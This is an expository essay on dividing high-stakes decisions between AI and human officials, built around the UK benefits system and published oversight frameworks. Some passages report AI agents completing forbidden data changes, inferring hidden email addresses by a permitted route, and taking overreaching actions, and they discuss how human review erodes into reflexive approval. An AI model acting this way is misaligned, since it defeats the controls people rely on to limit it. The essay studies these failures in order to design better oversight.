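# Controlled-boundary designs for AI in high-stakes decisions

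## What a controlled boundary is and what counts as an unknown failure

A controlled-boundary design divides a decision between a machine and a person by fixing in advance what the machine may do. In a welfare office, for example, software might retrieve the records for every claim, compare them and flag discrepancies, such as a declared wage that differs from the employer's figure. Only an official may refuse a claim, however damning the records look. Hospitals, lenders and courts have comparable arrangements. People who favour these designs expect them to reduce failures of a kind nobody foresaw and to make clear who is responsible when a decision turns out wrong.

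The design has no single accepted name. Engineers who study how people work with machines mostly call it function allocation, computer scientists human-in-the-loop, and lawyers human oversight, which some legislatures require. These terms are looser than "controlled boundary", because a system can have a person in the loop even if its designers never wrote down what the machine may not do.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) works much like the office just described. Trendall (2023), in *DWP amends personal data guidance to reflect use of ‘automated processing’*, quotes its policy that AI does not replace human judgement "to determine or deny a payment", and that a final decision "always involves a human agent". Western (2025), in *Social Security Benefits*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, repeated the assurance about human judgement. The policy leaves open the important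 question of how much the software may do before the official looks at a case.

### The four stages of a decision

People usually describe such work using the four stages that the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens set out in 2000. In the benefits office, the first stage, information acquisition, is fetching the claimant's records. The second, information analysis, is comparing those records and estimating how likely it is that something is wrong. The third, decision selection, is choosing whether to pay, refuse or ask for more evidence. The fourth, action implementation, is sending the money or the letter.

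Retrieval belongs to the first stage and pattern recognition to the second. Triage is harder to place. It sorts cases by urgency or risk, which determines who looks at them, when and how closely. The risk score is analysis, but sending one claimant to an investigator and leaving another alone is already a decision that affects them, even before anyone has refused a claim. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that in 2026 DWP was testing a model that picks claims for review, with staff deciding every case it picks. The same article cites research by the Administrative Fairness Lab in which only 21% of reviews found a payment error, so about four in five people under review went through the process without a payment error being found. That figure describes the review programme and does not measure the new model.

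Within each stage a machine can do more or less of the work. It might list every possible action, recommend one, or carry one out unless a person objects. Researchers combine the two dimensions into a degree of automation, which rises as the machine takes on later stages and does more of the work in each. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) notes that such scales are contentious, partly because they leave out how person and machine interact. The scales do explain where many designers put the boundary. For high-stakes work, Parasuraman and his co-authors recommended low to moderate automation of the last two stages, because a person who has to take over when automation fails may have lost track of the situation. A later meta-analysis of experiments found a critical boundary between analysis and choosing an action.

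### Division by stage and division by case

A designer can set the boundary between machine and human work by stage or by case. In division by stage, the machine gathers and analyses information in every case and a person makes every decision. In division by case, the machine decides routine cases by itself and passes the ambiguous or high-stakes ones to a person.

DWP has a tool of the first kind, or close to it. People who claim Employment and Support Allowance, a benefit for those whose illness or disability limits their work, describe their condition in their own words. DWP's *Employment and Support Allowance Online Medical Matching* explains that software matches this text to the closest entry on an official list, and that an automated system uses the match to register the claim. An agent then reviews the case and decides on the award. The system therefore takes one small action, registering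 the claim, before a person reviews the case.

DWP's handling of Universal Credit advances mixes the two divisions. Universal Credit is Britain's main working-age benefit, and an advance is an early payment to a new claimant; DWP provided 1.4 million of them in 2024–25. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) describes a model that scores requests for fraud risk. Requests with high scores go to an employee, who reviews the available information and approves or declines them. DWP says that a human always intervenes and decides, and calls this the "ultimate safeguard". That is true of the requests the model flags, but a request that no fraud control picks out may be paid automatically, without an official seeing it. The software therefore cannot refuse anyone, but its scores help determine which requests an official reads. DWP told a parliamentary committee in a letter that agents had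 rejected around 7,000 flagged requests over three years.

Writers often cite evidence for division by stage to support division by case, or the reverse, and this is rarely safe. An experiment in which people catch a machine's bad recommendations is relevant to division by stage, where a person sees every case, but not to cases the machine closes alone. A test showing that a model hands over to a person most of the cases it would get wrong supports division by case, but it doesn't show whether an official who sees every file with the machine's answer already filled in will check that answer. Irons and colleagues make a related point about scale: when humans and AI split the load, some cases will necessarily run without human intervention.

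Checking can fail through automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough scrutiny. DWP lists the possibility that human review might not be meaningful among the risks of its medical matching tool. In response, it trains agents to check the result and reminds them with a task on their screen. Computer Weekly's *Everything, everywhere, all at once* reports critics' objection that the mere presence of a person does not amount to meaningful involvement. For advances, DWP went further than training. The employee who handles a referral sees no risk rating and does not know that the model produced the referral, and the department mixes in referrals from a randomly chosen control group. The employee therefore has no machine rating to defer to. This seems to protect against automation bias better than a reminder, though it works only where the person can do without the machine's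 analysis.

### Stakes and ambiguity

Both divisions depend on some idea of which decisions matter most. "High stakes" covers both the size of the possible harm and how far anyone can undo it, and a decision can rate high on one and low on the other. DWP points out that a claimant who is refused an advance may ask again, and that the refusal does not settle the underlying claim. The harm is therefore reversible in principle, but less so for somebody with no money that week, since a successful second request does not undo the days they went without. A wrong payment is a loss to public funds, whereas the harm from a wrong refusal falls on the claimant, who is usually less able to bear it. A rule that reserves refusals for officials and lets approvals through reflects a judgement about that difference.

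Ambiguity, too, comes from either missing facts or disagreement over what the facts mean. If a claimant has not sent a payslip, software that retrieves records may well supply it. But officials who have every record can still disagree over whether two people who share a flat are living as a couple. Irons and colleagues similarly distinguish a lack of information from a poor understanding of how the problem is structured. They report that researchers see more reason to keep a person involved as uncertainty grows, but that AI may reduce uncertainty by gathering more information. Gathering information helps much more with missing facts than with disagreements over meaning.

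A model's low confidence is different from both senses of ambiguity. A model can give a middling score to a case that any official would find clear, and a very high score to one that an official would hesitate over. A computer therefore can't carry out the instruction "ambiguous cases go to a person" as written.

### Known errors, confident errors and unknown failure modes

The first claim for the boundary concerns failures that nobody anticipated, but most research counts errors of a type that the researchers already had in mind.

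The benefits office makes many known errors at a known rate. DWP checks a sample of claims every year and estimates how much it paid wrongly. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) puts overpayments from official error at about £1.0 billion in 2025–26, or 0.6% of benefit spending excluding the State Pension. Official error means wrong payments that arise from the authorities' own action, delay or mistaken assessment. The rate depends on who classifies the errors. Some claimants fail to declare income from other benefits that DWP itself pays them, and the department has counted these cases as claimant error. The head of the National Audit Office thinks they belong under official error, because the department had the information in its own records. DWP put the overpayments from failing to consider such income at £62 million across the benefits it measured. Better retrieval,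 which is on the machine's side of the boundary, could prevent many of them. That would be a real gain, but it would provide no evidence about unforeseen failures.

A confident error is a wrong output to which the machine assigns high confidence. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) calls such errors "unknown unknowns". The model gives each case a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1, and an error counts as confident if the model's label is wrong and the score is above a threshold set by the designer. In the paper's example, a model is trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour perfectly separates the two groups in those pictures, so the model may learn colour and ignore noses and whiskers. It would then label a white dog "cat" with high confidence.

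The white dog is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model was trained on and those it is used on. The model's own score does not reveal the error, because the score depends on the same thing the model wrongly learned about colour. Lakkaraju and colleagues therefore use an outside source of true answers to check a limited number of the confident cases. Their search method also assumes that the errors cluster, as the white dogs do, so finding one helps to find others.

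DWP's first medical matching tool made similar errors. It compared spellings, and it turned "Chronic Fatigue" into "Chronic Renal Failure". DWP reports no confidence score for the match, so the example fits the definition only loosely, but the tool relied on a surface feature much as the image model relied on colour. It matched only 35% of conditions correctly. A language model replaced it in 2024 and got 87% right on a test of 360 conditions. By then mismatches were a known error with a rough rate. DWP also gives a later monthly average of 91.4%, but that rate is less certain than it looks because a planned sample check of live matches was still outstanding.

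In the advances system, a stricter example would be a fraudulent request that follows a new pattern, scores as low risk and goes straight to payment. Fraud is prone to distribution shift because fraudsters change their methods.

An unknown failure mode is a way of failing that nobody had listed or tested for before it occurred. The definition does not depend on confidence, and the failure need not involve a machine. The nearest documented example from British benefits involves human officials. DWP wrongly recorded 26,000 carers as having received too much carer's allowance, a benefit for people who look after someone, and some faced demands for debts they did not owe. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee examined the errors, and the summary in Wired-Gov's *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers* attributes them to flawed guidance from the department. DWP will have to review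 200,000 cases, which it expects to take around two years. Officials who followed the guidance faithfully would have produced the wrong answer, and a checker who used the same guidance would have marked it correct.

It is debatable whether this was strictly unknown. The committee blamed weak leadership for letting the problem persist, which suggests that people knew about it for some time before anyone fixed it. A failure mode is unknown only as of a given date, and any example that can be cited has since been discovered.

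The categories can overlap. A confident error may be of a type the office has listed for years, and an unlisted failure may first appear as a run of confident errors. Lakkaraju and colleagues use "unknown" for errors where the model has no signal that it is wrong, whereas the supporters mean failures that designers and officials did not foresee. A study that finds fewer confident errors has therefore not yet shown fewer unknown failure modes. Random checks can help with both. A reviewer who opens a randomly selected claim may see that the outcome is wrong even if they cannot name the type of failure, provided they work from something better than the guidance that caused the mistake.

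### The two claims and the evidence that bears on them

Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026) set out the supporters' case in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*. People set the goals and sign off consequential decisions, while AI retrieves, triages and flags. The first claim is that this reduces unanticipated failures, because people and AI have different weaknesses. AI systems check consistently but may fail silently, with high confidence, in unfamiliar conditions. People tire and miss routine errors, but they bring context that AI lacks. The second claim is that the boundary makes responsibility clear, because an AI system cannot bear responsibility and people cannot delegate their accountability to it. Gonzalez and colleagues also warn that deployments without a clear theory of collaboration can lead to automation bias and a diffusion of responsibility.

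Each claim needs to be more precise before evidence can test it. "Fewer failures" has to mean fewer than under some alternative, because a boundary could produce fewer failures than full automation but more than officials working alone. The carers' case is a reminder that officials working alone are not an error-free baseline. For responsibility, being able to name the person who decided does not establish that the person had real control. Irons and colleagues cite the principle that people should control the decisions for which others hold them responsible. An official who signs what the screen proposes is easy to name, as is one who applies bad guidance, but in the carers' case the committee focused on the department's leadership rather than the individual official.

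Theory can show under what conditions a second decider catches what the first one misses, but not how often real offices meet those conditions. Tests on recorded data can show whether a machine would have handed over the cases it got wrong, but they cover only failures that were recorded and labelled. Laboratory experiments are the best guide to cause and effect because the researcher can move the boundary and keep everything else constant. However, the researcher also plants the errors, so only the participants don't know about them in advance. Trials and observation of systems in use involve real workloads and consequences, though an unlisted failure may be too rare to appear in the months a trial lasts.

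Unknown failure modes mostly come to light through case reports. These reports don't give the total number of decisions, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate, and disasters that officials quietly prevented go unreported. Legal sources show whom courts and statutes hold responsible, while surveys and interviews show whom people blame and whether officials feel free to overrule the screen. The person held legally responsible for a decision may not be the one people blame for it.

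## How published designs draw and enforce the boundary

Engineers, management researchers and government agencies have published many designs for dividing decisions between people and machines. A design shows that a boundary can be specified in enough detail to build and what its designers hope to gain, but not that the boundary works. Several of the writers acknowledge this limit. *Operationalizing trustworthy artificial intelligence in clinical and operational workflows* (Khashu, 2026) proposes that hospitals separate automated, augmented and exclusively human tasks, and states that it contains no empirical validation. The designs are still worth reading closely because they have to turn "a person decides when it matters" into a definite rule, and the published rules produce different answers for the same case.

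### Choosing which decisions stay with people

The simplest rule is a two-by-two grid. *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a 2026 briefing from MIT CISR, a business research centre, draws on interviews with 27 executives at nine companies. It rates decisions by ambiguity, meaning how unclear the data leave the answer, and by risk, meaning how serious and how hard to reverse a wrong answer would be. Companies can automate routine decisions, which are low on both, while a person watches for unusual patterns. For ambiguous but low-risk "exploratory" decisions, AI produces options and people choose. People lead "strategic" decisions, which are high on both, and AI supplies analysis.

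The last cell, and the most relevant here, covers "consequential" decisions, which have a clear answer but carry high risk. MIT CISR lets a machine make these within guardrails while people monitor it and handle exceptions. Its example is One NZ, a New Zealand telecoms company whose AI agents (programs built on language models that carry out multi-step tasks) can upgrade a customer's plan. One NZ's leaders ruled that the company must never get a price wrong, and it uses that rule to decide which customer interactions need a person. The grid requires human leadership only if a decision is both high-stakes and ambiguous, whereas supporters of the controlled boundary reserve a decision for a person if it is either. The briefing also describes high risk as financial, operational or reputational impact, which mostly means harm to the company, so a benefits office that copied the definition might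 give little weight to wrongly refusing a claimant.

*HAIF* (Bara, 2026) sets out a finer rule for teams that give office work to AI. The team scores each task on structure (how well defined the inputs and output are), verifiability (how feasible checking the output is), consequence of error, and the AI's demonstrated capability on that specific type of task. The scores place the task in one of four tiers or result in a ban.

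| Structure, verifiability, capability | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, high, mature | Tier 4 | Tier 3 | Tier 2 |
| High, high, established | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 2 |
| High, medium, established | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Medium, medium, established | Tier 2 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Medium, medium, emerging | Tier 2 | Tier 1 | No AI |
| Low structure or low verifiability | Tier 1 | Tier 1 | No AI |
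| Unproven capability | Tier 1 (pilot) | Tier 1 (pilot) | No AI |

In tier 1, a person does the work with the AI's help. In tier 2, the AI produces the output and a person reviews all of it before it goes out. In tier 3, people check only a sample afterwards. In tier 4, the AI works alone within set limits, with periodic audits. The right-hand column, which covers high-consequence outputs, never goes above tier 2, so a person reviews every one of these outputs before it goes out, however good the AI's record is.

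The table has no row for seven of the 36 possible combinations of structure, verifiability and capability, including a well-structured, easily checked task on which the AI's capability is still emerging. In Bara's own example, an invented software team puts a documentation update in tier 2, although no row supports that placement. The team then finds that the draft needs heavy revision and moves the task down to tier 1.

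A task can move to a higher tier only on the basis of results at lower tiers. Bara recommends at least three work cycles before a task moves from tier 1 to tier 2, five before tier 3 and eight before tier 4, with no critical errors during those cycles. Any team member can demote a task without formal approval. It is sensible to make promotion slower than demotion, but clean cycles are weak evidence about rare failures. A fault with a 10% chance of appearing in each cycle has a 43% chance of not appearing in eight cycles. Bara describes the thresholds as reasoned estimates that still need calibration.

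The grid and the table sort types of task, while Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, offer a rule for individual cases. Their method, O-I-B-A-R, is named for its steps: open, is, but, action and result. Staff state a rule, a condition under which it holds and a concrete case in which it failed, then look for the variable that distinguishes the success from the failure. In the paper's example, a company wants its agents to acknowledge an upset customer's feelings before discussing solutions. This goes wrong with a customer who keeps asking for the refund amount and grows more frustrated with every expression of sympathy. The variable is the kind of response the customer needs. Li and Zhao would pass a case to a person exactly when the system cannot reliably resolve a value on which the decision depends.

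Giving a person a specific question to answer is better than saying "complex cases go to a human". In the benefits office, the question might be whether two flatmates live as a couple.

However, the rule covers only variables already listed. If a claim depends on a variable that nobody thought of, no value is missing and no handover follows. Staff can add the variable after the failure. Li and Zhao also calculate how far a run of cases without a new variable should reassure staff. If each case independently has probability *p* of exposing a new variable, the chance of seeing none in *T* cases is (1 − *p*)^*T*. After *T* cases without one, staff can say with 95% confidence that *p* is at most about 3/*T*, so even after 300 such cases, a new variable could still appear in one case in a hundred. The calculation fails if the mix of cases changes, or if staff stop reporting failures, which Li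 and Zhao call "silence-induced false stability". They expect their rule to reduce both missed and needless handovers, but nobody has tested this.

Suppose an employer's records put a claimant's wage far above the limit, and the office has good reason to trust the figure. Under MIT CISR's grid, software could refuse the claim within guardrails. Li and Zhao's rule would not require a handover either, because it does not depend on the stakes. Bara's table classes a refusal as high-consequence, so an official must at least review it. Only the table is consistent with the principle that a person decides whenever the stakes are high, though the official may be reviewing a refusal that the AI drafted.

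### Enforcement by structure

Lehle and Kaesmayr (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone*, distrust any boundary that depends on a watchful operator, because people watch a machine less closely as it becomes more reliable. They want the order of the work to force human authorship at certain points, which they call non-delegable junctures. However capable the machine is, a step is non-delegable if people write the standards for doing it well and handing it to a machine would destroy those standards.

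One published design covers qualitative content analysis, in which researchers develop a set of categories and sort passages of text into them. People must choose the relevant concepts, accept or reject each category, and test the finished set in discussion with colleagues or the people under study. One agent may propose categories, and a second agent, which shares no context with the first, applies them. Both agents can read the method and the field's vocabulary, but only people can change them by issuing a new version. The second agent cannot start until the system finds a record that people have validated the categories. The system logs who or what performed each step, which version of the rules applied and which earlier outputs the step used.

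An investigator could use such a log to separate what a person wrote from what an agent produced, which supports the claim about responsibility. The log would not show why an agent reached its answer. Lehle and Kaesmayr point out that a language model's stated reasons may not match what drove its output. They also say they present no empirical validation and make no empirical claim about how the pattern affects practitioners.

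The gate opens when a validation record exists, so a hurried researcher could create one without reading the categories. This kind of structure guarantees that a person signs off, but not that they think about what they are approving, a weakness that testing might well expose. It is also uncertain whether the design would work in other fields. Lehle and Kaesmayr limit their three junctures to content analysis and leave other fields to define their own. In the benefits office, judging whether flatmates live as a couple looks like a good candidate for a juncture, whereas adding up wages does not, although a high-stakes refusal may depend on the sum.

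### Written rules and software permissions

An office can instruct an AI system not to refuse claims, or it can withhold the technical ability to record a refusal. Language models follow written instructions only probabilistically (*ActPlane*, 2026), so the instruction should be the weaker safeguard. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*.

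Researchers at the data company Redpanda gave agents based on four language models 71 office tasks in mock versions of two business systems. Some agents had no data-handling rules, some had six written rules, and some had the written rules plus a software layer between the agent and the records. The layer could block a request, narrow it or hide fields in the reply. Agents completed a forbidden change in 8.1% of trials without rules, 5.5% with written rules and 0.0% with the software layer added. Written rules reduced the share of final answers that repeated a protected value from 27.5% to 3.7%, but protected data still reached the agent in 52.1% of trials, compared with 55.1% without rules.

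Agents fulfilled 79.1% of tasks with written rules alone and 60.9% with the layer added. Part of that fall occurred because some tasks required a forbidden action, which the layer is meant to block. The share of trials in which an agent finished permitted work without a security failure rose from 22.0% to 58.9%. Millstone and colleagues chose tasks that the rules were expected to constrain, so the figures do not measure how often such a layer would obstruct ordinary work. The researchers did not test human approval.

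Permissions block the actions their author listed, but an agent may reach the same result by a permitted route. In four trials, agents worked out a hidden email address from a visible name and the organisation's usual address pattern. The method of enforcement also matters. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of permission systems, separates deterministic enforcement from systems in which a language model helps decide what to allow. Using a language model this way brings back some of the unreliability that permissions were meant to remove.

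When the rule is "ask a person", whether the boundary holds depends on that person's answer. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without a software background set "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. The software enforced the rules exactly as written, but agents still carried out 148 overreaching actions under these rules, and a person had approved 133 of those actions.

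### Designing the benefits office step by step

The design starts with a list of functions, because "processing claims" is too broad to score, and the next step is to score each one. The table below uses Bara's scheme with illustrative scores for an office whose software has been running for some time.

| Function | Structure, verifiability | Consequence | Capability | Result | What the software may do |
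|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve records | High, high | Low | Established | Tier 3 | Read named databases |
| Flag discrepancies | High, high | Medium | Established | Tier 2 | Write to a flag field |
| Rank claims for attention | Medium, medium | Medium | Emerging | Tier 1 | Suggest an order to staff |
| Pay a claim with no discrepancy | High, high | Medium | Mature | Tier 3 | Pay up to a fixed sum |
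| Judge whether two people are a couple | Low, low | High | Unproven | No AI | Nothing |
| Refuse a claim | Medium, medium | High | Emerging | No AI | Nothing |

On opening day every capability score would be "unproven", and the software could only assist. It would need at least eight clean cycles, three in tier 1 and five in tier 2, before it could pay anyone by itself. Changing one score in the ranking row can bar AI from ranking altogether, as would happen if the office treated a three-week wait for money as a high-consequence error. AI would still play a part in refusals even under a ban, because the official who refuses a claim works from records that the software retrieved and flagged.

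The third step turns the last column into permissions. In the benefits office, only an official's login could record a refusal. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), advises organisations to give each agent its own identity and only the tools and data its task needs, and to separate permission to read data from permission to change it. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that IMDA added case studies and new practices in May.

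Enforcing a boundary is hard because of what *ActPlane* calls a semantic gap between an intention in ordinary language and the concrete actions that software can block. For example, if the software may mark a claim "awaiting evidence" and such claims lapse after a month, it can in effect refuse a claim without touching the refusal field. Designers therefore have to trace what each permitted action leads to.

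The fourth element is the handover rule, under which the software might pass a claim to an official whenever it cannot reliably establish the claimant's earnings or household, or whenever the outcome would be a refusal. The first condition follows Li and Zhao, and the second reintroduces the stakes as a criterion. Reliability still needs a test, often a confidence threshold, but an error made with high confidence would pass it. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) combines fixed checkpoints with review requests that the system raises as it runs, for instance when unusual behaviour builds up. These requests could catch some problems that no rule covers, though the same paper warns that frequent or rushed requests make reviews worse. The office would also check a sample of the claims that the software paid, starting at the 20% that Bara suggests for teams without past data. If the feed of wage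 records failed, all claims would go to officials, in line with Khashu's advice that a degraded system should fall back to human control.

Published advice conflicts on the fifth step, choosing what the official sees. IMDA recommends short, clear approval requests instead of long logs, but *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that a short summary can hide the point at which the decisive action occurred. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, describes how caveats disappear as one document becomes another, so "best if demand stays above a certain level, with moderate confidence" becomes "optimal". In the benefits office, "the employer's figure may cover a different month" could become "wages do not match".

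A reasonable compromise is to show the two wage records side by side, with their dates and sources but no recommendation. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest further measures. The official could record a view before seeing the software's flag, much as DWP hides the risk rating from staff who handle advances. Auditors could compare the software's summaries with its raw logs to find discrepancies.

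Finally, the office would log each action, recording which official or program took it, the version of the guidance in force and the records consulted. This supports the claim about responsibility, but it may work against the claim about unforeseen failures. Li and Zhao warn that people may withhold or sanitise their accounts of failure once those accounts become lasting records with names attached. They raise the possibility of keeping records for learning separate from disciplinary ones. An office probably needs that separation if it wants to hear about failures it did not foresee.

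### How boundaries erode

A boundary can fail in practice even when the software still enforces it. Hill gives the example of a summarisation system that people come to treat as an independent verifier, although its permissions and its task have not changed. In the benefits office, officials might stop opening the wage records because the flag has usually been right. The software would then in effect be deciding which claims deserve doubt, a role its designers never gave it. Hill adds that a written policy gives little effective control if it cannot interrupt the work.

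Some changes that widen the machine's role are planned. One NZ's marketing teams review the customer lists that an agent draws up, and they may give it more autonomy as their confidence grows. Bara's promotions also give the machine a larger role. Unlike erosion, a planned change is one that somebody decides on, has evidence for and can reverse.

Human review can also become routine approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so the figure alone does not prove inattention. But *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by Anthropic's engineers, also reports "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default on several plans to a mode in which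 Claude works for longer without asking. It reported that this mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. Anthropic was evaluating its own product, but the change shows how habitual approval can become an argument for removing the approval step. That argument has some force if users were approving actions without reviewing them.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "oversight saturation", in which repeated requests lead reviewers to approve by reflex, possibly long before any failure gets through. An office in this state would have a complete log of human approvals and a good error record, so there may be no outward sign of the problem.

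Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents make the problem worse, because a reviewer has to follow many quick steps instead of judging one output. They cite research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. They also fear that reviewers will lose skill and that a feedback loop will form. If developers train a system on approvals from tired reviewers, they reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, and those summaries weaken later reviews. The loop is a hypothesis in a position paper, and much of the evidence on agents comes from people who supervise coding.

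Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for its user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that its user must authorise. This reply is persuasive for an office where software pays claims, but less so under division by stage, where the software only retrieves and flags and is closer to a search engine.

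To detect erosion in human review, Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an office track whether review times fall while approval rates stay constant, and plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. They concede that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data for other purposes. Planted errors also test only whether reviewers notice the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

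## The theoretical case that the boundary reduces unknown failures

The claim that a boundary reduces unknown failures has to rest partly on theory, because no office can test it by planting errors that nobody has thought of. Supporters give three reasons: a machine that cannot act has fewer ways to cause harm directly, a person has context that the machine lacks and so makes different errors, and a pause before action makes errors reversible. These reasons are sensible, but each depends on conditions an office may not meet.

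### Restricting what the machine can do

Most safeguards check for a specific cause of failure that a tester has imagined, such as software misreading a date. Withholding a permission instead prevents an effect, whatever its cause. For example, software that cannot record a refusal cannot refuse a claim because of a misread date, a corrupted file or a fault that nobody has imagined. This is probably the best theoretical argument for the boundary, since it doesn't require guessing what the unknown failure will be.

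The boundary protects only against what the software does directly. If the software attaches another person's wages to a claim, an official may refuse the claim because of them. Permitted actions can also add up to a forbidden one, as when software marks claims "awaiting evidence" until they lapse. A restriction can also cause harm by preventing a useful action. Software that may not stop payments will let one go to a fraudster over a weekend, when no official is at work. And people who are given a decision can make mistakes of their own, for example by following bad guidance of the kind that produced false debts for carers. The argument therefore shows that the software can do fewer kinds of damage by itself, but it does not show that the office as a whole will do less damage.

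### Whether the person makes different errors

If only officials can refuse claims, the value of the boundary depends on how often they catch the machine's mistakes. Suppose the machine errs in 2% of cases and the official independently misses 10% of those errors, meaning that the machine's error makes the official no more likely to be wrong on that case. Then 0.2% of cases (0.02 × 0.10) end with an uncaught error. If the official instead goes along with 60% of the machine's errors, the figure is 1.2%. In 100,000 claims, that is 1,200 uncaught errors rather than 200.

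This calculation leaves out the correct outputs that officials overturn. If officials overturn 1% of the machine's correct outputs, they add errors in 0.98% of cases. The total error rate is then 1.18% in the office with the independent official and 2.18% in the office with the compliant one, compared with the machine's 2% error rate on its own.

Officials and the machine can fail on the same cases even if the officials never see the machine's answer, because some cases are hard for both. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, modelled this for software that marks suspicious features on breast X-rays while a human reader decides whether to recall the patient. If the two search separately, the chance that both miss a feature is the product of their average miss rates plus a covariance, which is positive if cases that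 are hard for one tend to be hard for the other.

The table applies the idea to the benefits office, with invented figures that keep the averages at 2% and 10%. The errors are independent within each group of claims.

| Claims | Share of claims | Machine errs | Official errs | Both err |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 0.5% | 5% | 0.025% |
| Hard | 10% | 15.5% | 55% | 8.525% |
| All | 100% | 2% | 10% | 0.875% |

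Shared difficulty alone more than quadruples the 0.2%. Hiding the machine's answer protects against automation bias but would not remove failures caused by shared difficulty.

Improving the software has limits too. In a numerical example that Strigini and colleagues consider realistic in scale, reader and software together miss 18.9% of cancers. Cutting the software's miss rate tenfold on the easy cases, which make up 90% of the total, lowers the combined rate only to 18.7%. The same improvement on the difficult cases lowers it to 17.1%. Even with flawless software, 16.6% of cancers would be missed, because readers dismiss some that the software has marked. These results depend on readers behaving the same way after the software improves, and Strigini and colleagues warn that readers might become less attentive.

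Software engineers had already run into shared failure when they tried to make programs safer by having separate teams write several versions. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million tests each. Students at two universities had written the versions without consulting each other. Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures had been independent. About half of the faults appeared in more than one version. For example, several programmers checked only one of the two angles at which three points form a straight line. The experiment is only an analogy for a person and a machine, but it shows that working separately does not guarantee different mistakes.

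AI models seem to share fewer errors with people than with each other. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, put 3,957 questions to people and to AI models, including whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous. The correlation between errors was 0.41 for people and models, and 0.60 for two models. In one pairing, groups of three people were wrong on 37.5% of questions and the model on 34.7%. Both were wrong on 22%, compared with the 13% expected if their errors were independent. Shi and colleagues chose tasks on which people and models make many mistakes, so these rates do not carry over to routine claims. The results favour a person over a second AI as the checker, but they are also evidence against treating the person's errors as independent of the model's.

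When errors are rare, even a modest correlation matters a great deal. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, use this formula:

P(both err) = *e*_H × *e*_M + ρ × √(*e*_H(1 − *e*_H) × *e*_M(1 − *e*_M))

Here *e*_H and *e*_M are the error rates of the person and the machine, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the person errs 10% of the time and the machine 2%, the probability that both err is 0.002 + 0.042ρ. A correlation of 0.24 is enough to raise that probability from 0.2% to 1.2%, even though the person's own error rate hasn't changed.

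Guo and colleagues also derive a correlation threshold above which no rule for combining the two answers by stated confidence can beat the better decider working alone. Their formula for the threshold is exact only for deciders who do little better than chance, so an office that makes few errors could not use it to find its own threshold. The result also does not cover cases where discussion or fresh reasoning produces a new answer.

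Supporters use "context" to mean fresh information. Communications of the ACM's *The Context Problem in Artificial Intelligence* argues that people draw on obvious facts that nobody states and that machines therefore lack. The column's prediction that neural networks are unlikely to match human experts is out of date, but the argument about context doesn't depend on it. The argument requires only that the person has information the machine did not receive. For example, an official who telephones a claimant may learn that she has been in hospital and has not opened her post. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) defends variation in how people work as an asset that procedures and automation depend on. An official who departs from the script may ask a question that reveals a new problem.

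An office must let officials gather their own information to get this benefit. If they read only what the software retrieved, their evidence overlaps with the machine's. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who treats the machine's advice as independent and so counts the shared evidence twice. In the benefits office, an employer's wage figure and a flag based on that figure can look like two reasons to refuse a claim. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) shows mathematically that more overlap narrows the conditions under which the person and machine together do better than either alone. It also shows that a weak machine can make a person who double-counts evidence less accurate.

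### Claims that no official sees

All these calculations assume that an official looks at the case, but with triage the machine largely determines whether that happens. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 claims are fraudulent, and that a machine flags 5,000 claims, including 900 of the fraudulent ones. That is a good model by most standards, since 18% of flagged claims are fraudulent, compared with 1% overall. But no official opens the other 95,000 claims, which include 100 frauds. If officials miss a tenth of the frauds they do see, another 90 get through, and training officials better could reduce only those 90.

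Leaving a claim unflagged is therefore a decision that the machine makes alone. The tenth of frauds it misses is also unlikely to be a random sample. These frauds tend to look honest on the features the model uses, and a new type of fraud may well be among them. Officials cannot use their knowledge of context to catch them because they do not open unflagged files.

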